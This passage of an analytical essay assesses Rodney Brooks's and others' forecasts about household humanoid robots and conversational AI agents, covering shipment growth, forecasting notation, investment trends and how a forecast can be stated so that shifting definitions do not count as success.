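| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Not yet due |

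Brooks's record on robots looks excellent, partly because of his notation. A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction fails only if something happens too soon, so a forecaster could succeed by putting NET 2040 beside everything. Brooks is aware of this and planned a separate colour for events that still had not happened years after their NET date. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he admits that he had been far too optimistic about funding for research on elder care, although his date for the robot itself was safe.

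The conversational agent is the most revealing entry because Brooks gave a year for its use without "no earlier than". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that he had been too optimistic, since language models still lacked a proper memory of past events and did not keep learning. A more lenient scorer could call the prediction exactly right, because ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations by 2025 and Brooks had not specified how an agent had to meet the forecast's central requirement of keeping its context.

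Brooks also said in 2018 that such an agent would spread quickly because people already had Google and Amazon speakers at home. He was right that people would use a device they already owned, but that device was mainly the phone. This was a smaller version of the robot makers' mistake, and it weakened his forecast less because he had described what the agent would do separately from the machine it would run on.

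### Current forecasts for household humanoids

Brooks reports that the head of one humanoid company expects such robots to be in 10 per cent of American households by 2030. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so that would take about 13 million robots. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, which suggests perhaps 55,000 for the year. Even if every humanoid shipped from 2027 to 2030 went to an American home, shipments would have to multiply by about 3.6 every year to reach 13 million.

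Shipments grew faster than that in 2026, so the required growth rate alone does not rule out the forecast. But growing from a few thousand machines is much easier than growing from a few million. SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket by 38 per cent a year over eight years, which Brooks considers very high for a complex technology. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suggest a better way to make such forecasts, starting from how fast makers of earlier products expanded, how long factories take to build, and how many components suppliers can provide.

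Other forecasters have asked about price or ability instead of ownership. In 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would cost about $20,000 by 2030. NEO already sells at that price, so the answer depends mainly on what counts as general-purpose. The site's summary lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria as a factor that makes a "yes" more likely.

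In the expert panel's slow scenario for 2030, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional human help. In the moderate scenario, they can do so in any American home as fast and reliably as most people. Brooks expects that to take much longer, and doubts that even an expensive robot able to get around such homes will be ready by 2030. Each scenario also covers science, writing and driverless cars, so a panellist in 2030 may have to choose a single scenario for fields that have progressed at very different rates. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis already exceeds the scientific progress described in the slow scenario, while household robots have yet to reach the level it describes.

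The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, expected domestic humanoids to be "all demo and very little product" that year. That looks largely right, since the humanoid NEO was due to reach American customers only at the end of 2026 and still relies on remote operators. But Marcus gave no number, so he could have defended "very little" whether ten robots or several thousand reached homes.

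### Which lessons hold up

The early forecasts suggest that people should predict a function separately from the device that will provide it. Brooks's conversational agent supports this, as does the history of household robots, in which robotic cleaning spread through low, round vacuum cleaners rather than humanoid robots. A forecast that machines will do more housework may therefore prove correct even if NEO and its competitors fail.

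A second candidate is that hardware spreads more slowly than software. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks separates the pace of research, hype, large-scale use and economic change, and argues that people often confuse them. He thinks software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware even longer. When a reader suggested these cycles were getting shorter, he called that the mistake of believing this time is different. ChatGPT is a strong counterexample to his figure for software, since it spread around the world in under three years. His figure may fit companies that have to reorganise their work around a program better than it fits people who only have to open an app.

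The evidence on hardware supports his view. One of the companies he founded took more than two decades to put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, even though the machine is fairly simple. Sales of AI wearables suggest that software also spreads slowly when people must buy a new device to use it. It is therefore useful for a forecaster to ask what people will have to buy, learn or rearrange before they can start using a technology.

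Investment is a poor measure of demand for humanoids. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* describes a failed prediction that funding would fall as companies struggled to find customers. Instead, it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Investors can pay for years of development before households buy anything, so the forecasters may have been right to doubt the market but expected investors to lose confidence too soon.

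Dates from forecasters with products to sell deserve particular caution, even when the forecasters are sceptics. Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial reason to doubt walking ones. But he lists what humanoids cannot yet do: get up after a fall, recharge themselves, or physically support an old person. A buyer could observe each of these limits, so his argument is easier to check than most.

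He also warns that companies can appear to meet a forecast by changing what its words mean. People once used "self-driving" for cars that needed no human help, but today's driverless taxis rely on remote staff in situations they can't handle. The same could happen with household humanoids if a remote operator does the difficult chores. A forecast could guard against this by stating that, by the end of 2030, at least 1 per cent of American households will own or rent a humanoid that loads their dishwasher every week without a remote operator. A representative survey could measure how many households have one, and the makers' operating records could show whether remote operators were involved.
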